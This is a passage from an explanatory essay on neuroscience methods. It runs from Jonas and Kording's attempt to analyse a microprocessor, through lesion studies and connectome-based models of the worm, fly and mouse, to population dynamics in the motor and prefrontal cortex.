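Here W gives each transistor's share in each of a few components, and H gives the strength of each component at each moment. Jonas and Kording used a version in which neither table may contain negative numbers. They chose six components because six gave the most interpretable results, then compared the components with 25 signals of known purpose. Two components closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

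The chip does use a clock, and it does read and write, but someone who knew both facts would still not know how it decodes an instruction. A neuroscientist would be pleased with a similar result from a brain, and might conclude that the brain uses these variables.

### What follows from the failure

Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor at every moment, so finer recordings could not have made these methods succeed. Longer recordings of the same games probably wouldn't have helped either. This is good evidence against the belief they set out to test, that applying the usual algorithms to bigger datasets will produce insight.

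The data covered every part of the chip, but only while it was starting three games. Jonas and Kording write that the lesions would have meant far more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. For instance, if they had recorded it running a program that only added numbers, the busiest transistors might have led them to the adder. So the experiment doesn't show whether the problem was a shortage of concepts, the wrong kind of measurement, or weak analysis. Jonas and Kording suggest improvements in all three areas: experiments that isolate one computation, theories that tell researchers to look for something like an adder, and algorithms that search for hierarchies.

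The experiment also doesn't show that no method would work. Specialists in hardware security regularly analyze unfamiliar chips, and *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of their field, cites methods for extracting functional modules and identifying control registers from a list of a chip's gates and connections. These engineers already know what a register is and roughly what one looks like in a circuit, so their success supports the concepts side of the debate, at least for systems that people designed. Jonas and Kording's own conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They think neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking".

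### Are brains too different from chips?

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop in 2015, some listeners told him they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who thought the study expressed something that "most thoughtful people believe but haven't said out loud". Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike the 6502, brains vary their responses, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn.

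Sejnowski also proposed the converse experiment, which was to study a brain with a logic analyzer, an instrument engineers use on microprocessors. He told Live Science that it would fail completely "because the brain isn't a digital chip". By the same reasoning, a method could fail on a chip and still work on a brain.

Jonas and Kording anticipated some of this, and reply that many of the differences make the chip easier to analyze and that there is little reason to expect any of their methods to be more meaningful on brains. Their reply is persuasive for Granger causality and matrix factorization, general statistical tools that neuroscientists also use on very different kinds of recording, but less so for lesions. As Sejnowski pointed out, any number of programs can run on one chip, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Donkey Kong is a list of instructions stored outside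 the processor, so nobody could have found it by damaging the processor. An animal's skills depend on its wiring, so damaging the wiring might reveal more.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested lesions on a system without this problem. They evolved a small artificial network to play Space Invaders, with 12 inputs describing the screen and six possible actions. Its skill was entirely in its connections. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, so it was not a strong player but had clearly learned something.

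Single lesions gave contradictory results. Removing one neuron, labeled 0, did little harm, but removing one of its 11 connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion. Fakhar and Hilgetag explained this by the role of neuron 0, which stands for "no action". An input labeled −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the network chooses "no action" too often, and the player stands still. If the input from −4 is also removed, neuron 0 stays quiet and the network plays well again. Neurologists have seen a similar effect in cats and humans, in which a second injury partly restores an ability that the first one disrupted.

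To deal with such cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in score when a part is added to a working group of other parts, taken over all the orders in which one could assemble the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the loop and the input matter:

| Loop | Input from −4 | Score |
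|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 300 |
| removed | intact | 100 |
| intact | removed | 300 |
| removed | removed | 300 |

The loop adds 200 points if the input is present and nothing if it is absent, so its Shapley value is 100. The input subtracts 200 points if the loop is missing and nothing otherwise, so its value is −100. A researcher who made only single lesions would have called the input harmless. In the real network, the method ranked neuron 0 as the most important and traced its importance to the loop.

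So single lesions can mislead even when a system's skill lies in its wiring, which weakens Sejnowski's objection. But Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that Shapley values measure how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They found the mechanism by examining the activity of the few neurons they had identified with the method. The number of possible combinations of parts doubles with each part added, so researchers can only sample them in a large network.

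### No player, no hypothesis and few interventions

Nobody was playing the games during the recordings, because the simulator was too slow, at about 1,000 clock cycles a second, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Krakauer and colleagues therefore call the recordings fragments of activity rather than behavior. They add that a complete recording of someone playing would not have helped much, because Jonas and Kording weren't testing any hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including the positions of the figures, the score and the response to the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets the game's requirements.

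This would help somewhat. An engineer who saw the score rise would suspect that something in the machine adds. But careful study of Donkey Kong would mostly reveal the game's rules, which are in the program. It would be hard to guess from one game that the processor's own job is to carry out whatever instructions it receives. Short programs that each exercise one operation would be more informative. Jonas and Kording mention this possibility but didn't pursue it because neuroscientists can't load custom code into an animal. That seems a little too strict, since neuroscientists do design tasks to isolate an ability, as the International Brain Laboratory did with its striped patches.

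In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster of Stanford raises a related objection. Neuroscientists can stimulate neurons as well as destroy them, and Jonas and Kording didn't try the equivalent. Benster outlines how it might go. A researcher varies the voltages on one transistor and learns that it is a switch. The researcher then does the same with a handful of connected transistors to learn the logic gates. Next, the researcher sets the inputs of larger circuits and reads their outputs to learn, for example, that one of them adds. With the wiring diagram, the researcher could assemble these findings into the hierarchy that engineers use.

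The plan is plausible for the chip, but it requires knowing where each module begins and ends. Someone testing an arbitrary group of 50 transistors might get half an adder and part of a register. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy describes the brain.

Jonas and Kording say they applied their methods naively. They used tools that graduate students learn, and Medical Xpress (2017) noted that they hadn't tried every existing method. Their results therefore reflect common practice rather than the best a specialist could do. They think common practice is a fair target. For example, they call the step from Granger causality to real causes "tentative at best" but point out that large parts of neuroscience rely on it.

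Some of the findings were also correct, including several of the causal arrows and the signals for the clock and for memory. Even a partly correct list of possible connections is useful, since it gives a researcher places to intervene. But Jonas and Kording could sort the true arrows from the false ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. Someone studying a brain would need further experiments to tell them apart.

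### A second attempt on the same chip

Five years later, Kording returned to the chip with Xinyue Wang to see whether a better method could recover causes from recordings. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, first needed a list of true causes. The wiring diagram wasn't enough, because it shows which transistors are connected but not which way the influence runs. So they disturbed one transistor at a time during Donkey Kong and compared every other transistor with its normal course over the next half-cycle of the clock:

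effect of i on j = average of |state of j after disturbing i − normal state of j|

If the result was above zero, they counted i as a cause of j. They repeated this in 320 stretches of the game. In one stretch, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal.

They then trained a neural network to predict, from undisturbed recordings of two transistors, whether the first affects the second. They trained it on one half of the chip and tested it on the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.01, the network averaged 0.48, while Granger causality and simple correlation each averaged 0.13. It did about as well on Pitfall (0.44) and Space Invaders (0.49), though its training data included neither game.

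The recordings therefore contained causal information that the standard methods had failed to extract, so part of the original failure was due to weak analysis. But training the better method required the results of a huge number of interventions, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. Wang and Kording also tried the method on simulated brain scans, and it did very well on most of them but less well on a few that differed greatly from its training examples. Even a perfect list of which transistors affect which would leave a researcher far from understanding the processor's cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

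Disturbing one transistor affected many others at one moment in the game but very few at two earlier moments. Disturbing another affected nothing, even though it was wired to its neighbors. A single causal diagram would therefore misdescribe even this chip, because what a part can affect depends on what the rest of the chip is doing.

### Testing methods where the answer is known

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on systems with a known ground truth before trusting them on brains. Jonas Lab's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes the problem this would solve. Researchers need the right data to tell whether an algorithm is useful, but they can't tell whether the data are useful until they have tested the algorithm. A simulated chip avoids this problem because researchers can record from it for any length of time and already know how it works.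 Jonas told *Communications of the ACM* that he hoped to move on to much larger processors.

In a famous precedent from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found spots of apparent brain activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Everyone knew that a dead fish had no brain activity, so the analysis was clearly at fault. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same kind of check for tinnitus research and suggests that even trivial systems could be used.

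Other researchers have taken up parts of the proposal. The survey *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) includes the chip among the datasets for testing methods that infer causes. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) addresses what should count as passing such a test. Under its definition, a researcher has to predict the smallest interventions that would make the system behave in some other desired way. Jonas and Kording's lesions would not qualify, because they showed only how to stop a game.

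Sejnowski's logic analyzer, which would do very well on the 6502 and be useless for neuroscience, shows the risk in relying on one test system. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers artificial networks for this reason. Their units add up many weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and they learn their tasks instead of following a designer's plan. Lindsay argues that the test system needs to satisfy the assumptions built into the method. For example, most artificial networks have no rhythms, so they are a poor place to test methods that depend on brain rhythms.

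Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works, because a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis toward it without noticing. Jonas and Kording may have done this to some degree in the chip study, when they picked the number of components that was easiest to interpret and compared the components with signals they already knew to be important. Lindsay proposes grading a method by what its results make possible, instead of checking them against a known answer. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, the second for results that offer only some intuition, the third for results that suggest a specific new experiment, and the highest for results that the experiment then confirms.

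For example, suppose a network recognizes handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into a part that represents the digit and a part that represents the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise part should make the network more accurate. Lindsay wants researchers to choose their methods and networks in advance and to report every outcome, including the failures that usually go unpublished.

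This procedure can catch a false account but is less likely to catch an incomplete one. If Jonas and Kording had not known how the chip worked, they could have stopped its clock, seen all activity stop, and given their analysis the top grade without suspecting that the chip also decodes instructions. They could see what their methods had missed only because they already had a full account of the chip. Some interpretability researchers have since built artificial networks that run a known algorithm, which allow the same check in a system closer to a brain.

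## Complete wiring diagrams of the worm, the fly and a piece of mouse cortex

Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of their chip, but sorting the transistors by their connections revealed little about how the chip carries out instructions. Neuroscientists have comparable diagrams, called connectomes, of a worm's nervous system and a fly's brain, and a less finished one of a piece of mouse cortex. These are a good test of what structural data can explain when they are nearly complete.

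### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after more than a decade of tracing the neurons by hand in electron microscope images. In 1985, before the map was finished, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to pick out the neurons between the worm's touch sensors and its muscles, then killed some of them with a laser to learn which ones make the worm back away. But nobody could use the map to calculate what a worm would do.

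One reason is that the wiring doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and affect cells that the neurons don't touch. A map of contacts can't show this extrasynaptic signaling.

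Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used worms genetically modified for both optogenetics and calcium imaging. They held each worm still under a microscope and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

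Only 1,310 pairs of neurons (6 percent) passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. These pairs weren't necessarily in direct contact, because the signal could have traveled through other neurons. Directly wired neurons were more likely than others to affect each other, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs passed a separate test for having no effect.

To compare the atlas with the whole wiring diagram, the researchers simulated the worm's network. They took the strength of each connection from the diagram and estimated its sign from gene activity, then stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time. They scored how well the simulated responses matched the atlas using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average response for every pair. The score was below 0. They then fitted the signs and strengths to the measurements, without adding any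 connections. The match improved but remained poor, which suggests that unknown signs and strengths were only part of the problem.

Extrasynaptic signaling was another part. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would not affect three types of neuron. All three responded strongly, but these responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms with defective extrasynaptic signaling. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, about as quickly as other pairs do.

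The simulation's other assumptions, such as how fast neurons respond, may have made the wiring look like a worse predictor than it is. The modified worms also crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, so their signaling may not have been normal either. But the atlas predicted which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

The atlas indicates that the worm's wiring diagram was nearly complete for contacts between neurons but not for the signals they send, so for many questions researchers had the wrong kind of measurement. The worm therefore doesn't prove that complete data fail to bring understanding. But the atlas has yet to show that better measurements will explain behavior, because the worms were held still during recording.

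### The fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which the BRAIN Initiative helped pay for. Another team had already photographed slices of one female's brain. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, then scientists, trained proofreaders and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The map contains 139,255 neurons, of more than 8,400 types, and 54.5 million synapses between them.

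Even this map has gaps. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but the receiving side of more than half of them lies on fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to another, because the images aren't sharp enough to show them.

A great advantage of the fly over the mouse is that a map of one fly is a reference for other flies, much as one human genome is for other people. When researchers compared the fly map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the strong connections largely agreed.

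### Predicting how a fly feeds

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated the fly's brain to see whether its wiring would predict which neurons are involved in this response.

They treated all the neurons as identical. Each one has a voltage, v, that rests at −52 millivolts. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires a spike and v returns to its resting value. Between spikes, the neuron follows two equations:

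dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it signals to changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. It rises if the firing neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. The researchers inferred each neuron's type from software predictions of the chemical it releases. They adjusted only the 0.275 and took the other values from earlier work. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at the same moment.

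The researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. At a typical level of stimulation, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

They then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, both in the simulation and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of those also caused extension. So 101 of the 106 predictions, or 95 percent, were correct. However, because only 14 types had an effect, predicting "no effect" for every type would have been correct 87 percent of the time.

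The model's surprising predictions are more persuasive. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons discourage feeding unless the sugar is strong, and that bitter-sensing neurons block feeding even on strong sugar. Experiments confirmed these predictions. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate the cell strongly.

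Altogether, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91 percent were correct. Excluding the test of 106 types, 84 percent were correct. Some of the errors probably came from known simplifications in the model. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so the model can't show what happens when one neuron stops another from inhibiting a third. The model also failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea is needed for feeding. Usnea appears to signal with peptides, which the model doesn't include.

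The researchers also began with a lot of knowledge that wasn't in the wiring diagram. They chose a behavior for which earlier experiments had identified the taste neurons at one end of the circuit and the motor neurons at the other, and they knew that the circuit triggers feeding. The diagram helped them work out the circuitry in between.

Other researchers had to assume more about what a circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used the wiring of the fly's visual system to build a network with 734 adjustable values. They set these values by training the network to detect motion, which earlier experiments had shown is one of the system's tasks.

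In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the wiring that six types of neuron help flies see shapes. Seung calculated each type's receptive field, the part of the scene that affects a neuron, and concluded that the neurons signal the orientation of what appears there. The prediction is new, but researchers developed the concepts of receptive fields and orientation tuning decades earlier by recording from neurons in other animals.

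### The virtual flies of 2026

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which is comparable to a spinal cord. The map covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. After the final version came out in September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date. The cord carries commands to the body, so researchers can use this map to try to connect a simulated brain to simulated legs and wings.

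In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and looks for food, next to an animation of its simulated brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim, and others said that it had "uploaded" a fly. But Eon Systems' own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step. The website Human Progress mentioned an accuracy of 95 percent in predicting motor behavior, but that figure belongs to an earlier model without a body. The figure matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' model on the 106 types of neuron.

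Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers used a network based on the worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking like a fly. If deep learning can still produce fly movements from that wiring, a lifelike video is weak evidence that a model has captured how the fly's brain works.

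The male map inspired many more videos, including one of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the videos with available code and found that most of them don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator had trained it on one track, and it made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" and that getting the full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

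### The mouse

In 1979, Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimeter of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has come fairly close to providing both. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project did this with a single mouse.

The researchers first recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons in the mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos over 14 sessions. They used calcium imaging, which doesn't show individual spikes. They then cut the same tissue into almost 28,000 slices, supervising the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. The images cover about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain and contain more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

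Tracing the axons takes the most work. By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections, yet only 1,433 neurons had corrected axons, and many of those axons were incomplete. An extensive axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. At that rate, correcting every axon in the volume by hand would take hundreds of person-years.

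In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the combined data to study which neurons connect. They compared the partners of 148 neurons with cells that didn't connect to those neurons even though their dendrites came within 5 thousandths of a millimeter of the neurons' axons. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, they used Wang and colleagues' predictive model of the mouse visual cortex to estimate the neurons' responses to 250 video clips that the mouse had never seen.

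Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and across layers and between visual areas. Earlier studies had mostly found this pattern, called like-to-like wiring, within a single layer of the primary visual cortex.

They also separated similarity in what neurons respond to from similarity in where in the scene they respond to it. Axons tended to run close to the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either way. But among neurons close enough to connect, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely. This would have been very hard to discover without data on both wiring and activity from the same tissue.

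The rule is only a weak tendency. For instance, synapses between similar neurons were larger, but the correlation was 0.032, so similarity accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in size. The data also come from one mouse, and the analysis covers only connections between excitatory neurons.

The idea behind the study is much older than the data. In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that neurons strengthen their connections when they are active together, which would produce like-to-like wiring. The researchers also found that neurons receiving signals from the same cell resemble one another more than they would if each had been chosen only for its similarity to that cell, a pattern that a rule about pairs of neurons doesn't predict.

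To explore what like-to-like wiring might be for, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. The network also developed like-to-like wiring, and removing those connections hurt its performance more than removing equally strong connections chosen at random. This suggests the hypothesis that like-to-like connections help the mouse process images too, though its cortex may use them differently.

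### Missing data or missing ideas

The feeding simulation supports the data side of the debate. Theorists had used its model neuron for decades, so it was the map that made the new predictions possible. The simulation's failures also support that side, because they mostly suggest that more measurements are needed, such as which neurons are active at rest and which release peptides. If the errors remained after researchers added these measurements, that would be better evidence that they lacked an idea.

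The concept side can point out that in these successes, researchers already knew what to ask. Shiu and colleagues asked how taste leads to feeding, and Ding and colleagues could look for like-to-like wiring because theorists had given them reasons to expect it. These results don't show that a connectome would reveal the purpose of a circuit nobody understood.

The neurons that run from the fly's central brain back to its visual areas are a good test case. Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 524 of them, and half of all neurons in the visual areas receive at least five synapses from this group. The map shows many of the cells they connect to, but the function of most of the 524 is still unknown. Recording them while a fly behaves naturally might be enough to find out, though the wiring offers only hints about which behavior to choose.

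The successes with flies may also be hard to repeat in mice. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's circuits do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Two mice with different experiences may use similar-looking circuits for different things, so a complete map of one mouse's brain might explain less about other mice than the fly map does about other flies.

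## Neural population dynamics: a concept that came with large recordings

Wiring diagrams have mostly helped neuroscientists answer questions they already had. Neural population dynamics is the best candidate for a new idea that came out of bigger datasets. On this view, neuroscientists should explain how the combined activity of many neurons changes over time, because the odd behavior of single neurons may only make sense as part of that pattern. The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* calls the best-known study of this kind, published in 2012, "foundational" and reports more than 1,500 citations. It is less clear how much of the idea came from data, since theorists had already studied the dynamics of model networks for decades.

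### State spaces and manifolds

Suppose a laboratory records three neurons, which at one moment fire 10, 40 and 5 spikes a second. The laboratory can plot these rates as the point (10, 40, 5) in a space with one axis for each neuron. The space is called the state space, and the point is the population's state at that moment. As the firing rates change, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. With 100 neurons the space has 100 axes, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

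Neurons don't vary independently, so the points don't fill the space. If the third neuron always fires at half the rate of the first, every point lies on a flat sheet, and two numbers are enough to locate it. A neural manifold is a surface like this, flat or curved, with fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Researchers find manifolds with dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that includes the matrix factorization Jonas and Kording tried on their chip.

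The most common method is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the neurons' covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. One way to turn them into a number of dimensions is the participation ratio:

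participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If the variances are 6, 3 and 1, their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 46, so the ratio is 10²/46, or about 2.2 dimensions. Three equal variances would give exactly 3, and having all the variance in one direction would give 1.

Weak dimensions add little to the participation ratio. Adding a hundred dimensions with a variance of 0.01 each would raise it only from 2.2 to 2.6. The ratio therefore measures how many dimensions dominate the activity, and it can be small even if many others carry real signals.

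### The dynamical view

For decades, researchers who recorded from the motor cortex, which helps control movement, asked what each neuron represents. They treated its firing rate as a function of properties of the movement:

firing rate = f(hand speed, target position, …)

Researchers never agreed on which properties of movement the neurons represented. Many neurons had complicated responses, and some changed their preferred direction in the middle of a reach.

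The dynamical view starts from a different equation:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state of the population, u is the input from elsewhere, and dx/dt is how fast the state is changing and in which direction. The population's present activity helps determine its activity a moment later, much as a pendulum's position and velocity determine where it swings next. On this view, a neuron may fire because its activity is a step in producing a movement, even if its firing rate doesn't represent any property of that movement.

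A simple example has two dimensions:

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The matrix for this system has zeros on its diagonal and −ω and ω off it. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that its entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. Multiplying the first equation by x₁ and the second by x₂, then adding them, gives −ωx₁x₂ + ωx₁x₂ on the right-hand side. This is zero, so x₁² + x₂² never changes. The state therefore stays at the same distance from the origin and can only move in a circle.

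If ω is 12.6 radians a second, the state makes two turns a second. Starting from (1, 0), it reaches (0, 1) after an eighth of a second and (−1, 0) after a quarter. x₁ and x₂ each rise and fall like a wave, with x₂ a quarter of a cycle behind. The starting state determines the size of the circle and where on it the motion begins, but not the direction or rate of turning.

### Rotations during reaching

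In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues looked for this pattern in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. The monkeys reached for targets on a screen, sometimes curving around barriers. They saw each target before they were allowed to move, which gave them time to prepare. Each of the nine datasets covered 27 to 108 types of reach, and the researchers averaged every neuron's firing over many repetitions of each type.

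They reduced each dataset to its six strongest principal components, fitted dx/dt = Mx with M restricted to skew-symmetric matrices, and found the plane with the strongest rotation. In the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the state rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. This plane accounted for 28 percent of the variance on average, and the two or three planes with rotations together typically accounted for 50 to 70 percent.

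Churchland and colleagues could now explain why a neuron's preferred reach during preparation barely predicts its preferred reach during the movement, which had puzzled researchers. This mismatch is odd if the neuron represents a direction, but natural in a rotating system, where preparation sets the starting state and each neuron's firing mixes waves that are out of step with each other.

A method that can only describe rotations will yield a best-fitting rotation for any data, so the controls are important. When the researchers shuffled the data, the rotations disappeared. They also simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity and, separately, neurons tuned to a mixture of position, velocity and acceleration, with the same number of neurons and the same noise as the real recordings. Neither simulation produced consistent rotations, nor did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. A skew-symmetric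 matrix fitted the neural data almost as well as an unrestricted matrix did, but in both simulations it fitted much worse than the unrestricted one.

The researchers also showed how rotations could produce a movement that isn't rhythmic. By adding a fast rotation to a slow one, they reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. They chose a new size and starting point for both rotations for each type of reach, so the close fit shows only that rotations would be sufficient. Reaches at different speeds provided a better test. In the model, faster reaches use larger rotations at the same speed, although one would expect neural activity to unfold faster. In the two monkeys that were told how fast to reach, the neural state rotated at about the same speed for fast and slow reaches, and the rotations were larger for fast reaches.

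### Could something simpler produce the rotations?

In 2019, Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues published a critique, *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* of rotational dynamics. They argued that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak firing one after another, in an order that stays the same across conditions. A standard identity shows why. If a neuron's firing follows a wave with a delay of φ, then

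cos(ωt − φ) = cos φ × cos ωt + sin φ × sin ωt

Every neuron's activity is a mixture of the same two waves, whatever its delay, so the population's state rotates in a plane. The neurons don't have to influence one another, since another part of the brain could be activating them in order. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, a 2024 paper, proposes that a wave of activity spreading across the cortex could produce such a sequence.

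The critics are right that a rotation and a sequence are two descriptions of the same data. But the sequence barely changes between reaches in opposite directions, and this was still a discovery, because a population of neurons tuned to velocity would not behave that way. In 2017, Cunningham and Gamaleldin Elsayed tried a stricter control. They generated random datasets that kept the real data's correlations across time, neurons and types of reach, and found that the real recordings had more rotational structure than these correlations would explain.

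The analysis doesn't find strong rotations everywhere either. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) found prominent rotations in the motor cortex, but they were largely absent in the neighboring supplementary motor area, which is also active during reaching. When monkeys grasp objects, even the motor cortex doesn't show the same rotations. But *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* reports rotations in two people with the motor neuron disease ALS, who moved a cursor with an index finger.

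It is harder to show that the motor cortex generates the rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports similar rotations in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the arm, and in the motion of the arm itself. In the somatosensory cortex of two monkeys, the skew-symmetric fit had an average R² of 0.51, compared with 0.66 for the unrestricted fit. The rotations might therefore come from a loop in which the brain moves the arm, senses the result and corrects the movement. Churchland and colleagues had expected feedback to shape the activity, but pointed out that the first 150 milliseconds or so of the neural trajectory occur before the hand moves. Feedback from the arm can't explain that part, though input from other brain areas could.

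### Judging color or motion

The dynamical view has also changed how researchers think about decisions. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed two monkeys a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue signaled whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main color. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and the same dots could require opposite answers depending on the cue.

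A common theory was that the brain filters out irrelevant information early. If so, while the monkey is judging color, motion should hardly affect its prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions. The researchers analyzed 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that could mix several cells. Most of the single neurons responded to a mixture of color, motion, the cue and the monkey's choice. The researchers could separate these four variables by fitting a direction in state space to each.

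They found that irrelevant motion moved the state along the motion direction almost as much as relevant motion did. This was true of both monkeys for motion, but clear in only one for color. Something in the prefrontal cortex seemed to use the same input in one context and ignore it in the other.

To find out how that could work, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on a similar task, specifying the correct answers but not how to reach them. The network's activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, and because the researchers knew all of its connections, they could analyze why. The network had learned a line attractor for each context, which is a row of states where activity stays when the input stops. The activity's position along the line recorded the evidence so far.

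An invented example shows how the network ignores an input. Let the line attractor be the horizontal axis. A pulse of motion evidence moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a pulse of color evidence moves it to (1, −1). Both pulses have moved it one unit toward the same choice. The state then returns to the line, and the context determines the route:

| Context | State returns parallel to | After a motion pulse | After a color pulse |
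|---|---|---|---|
| Judge motion | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Judge color | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

When the task is to judge motion, the return doubles the effect of the motion pulse and cancels the effect of the color pulse. When the task is to judge color, the reverse happens. Mante and colleagues call the direction at right angles to the return path the selection vector. The more an input overlaps with this vector, the more of that input the network keeps.

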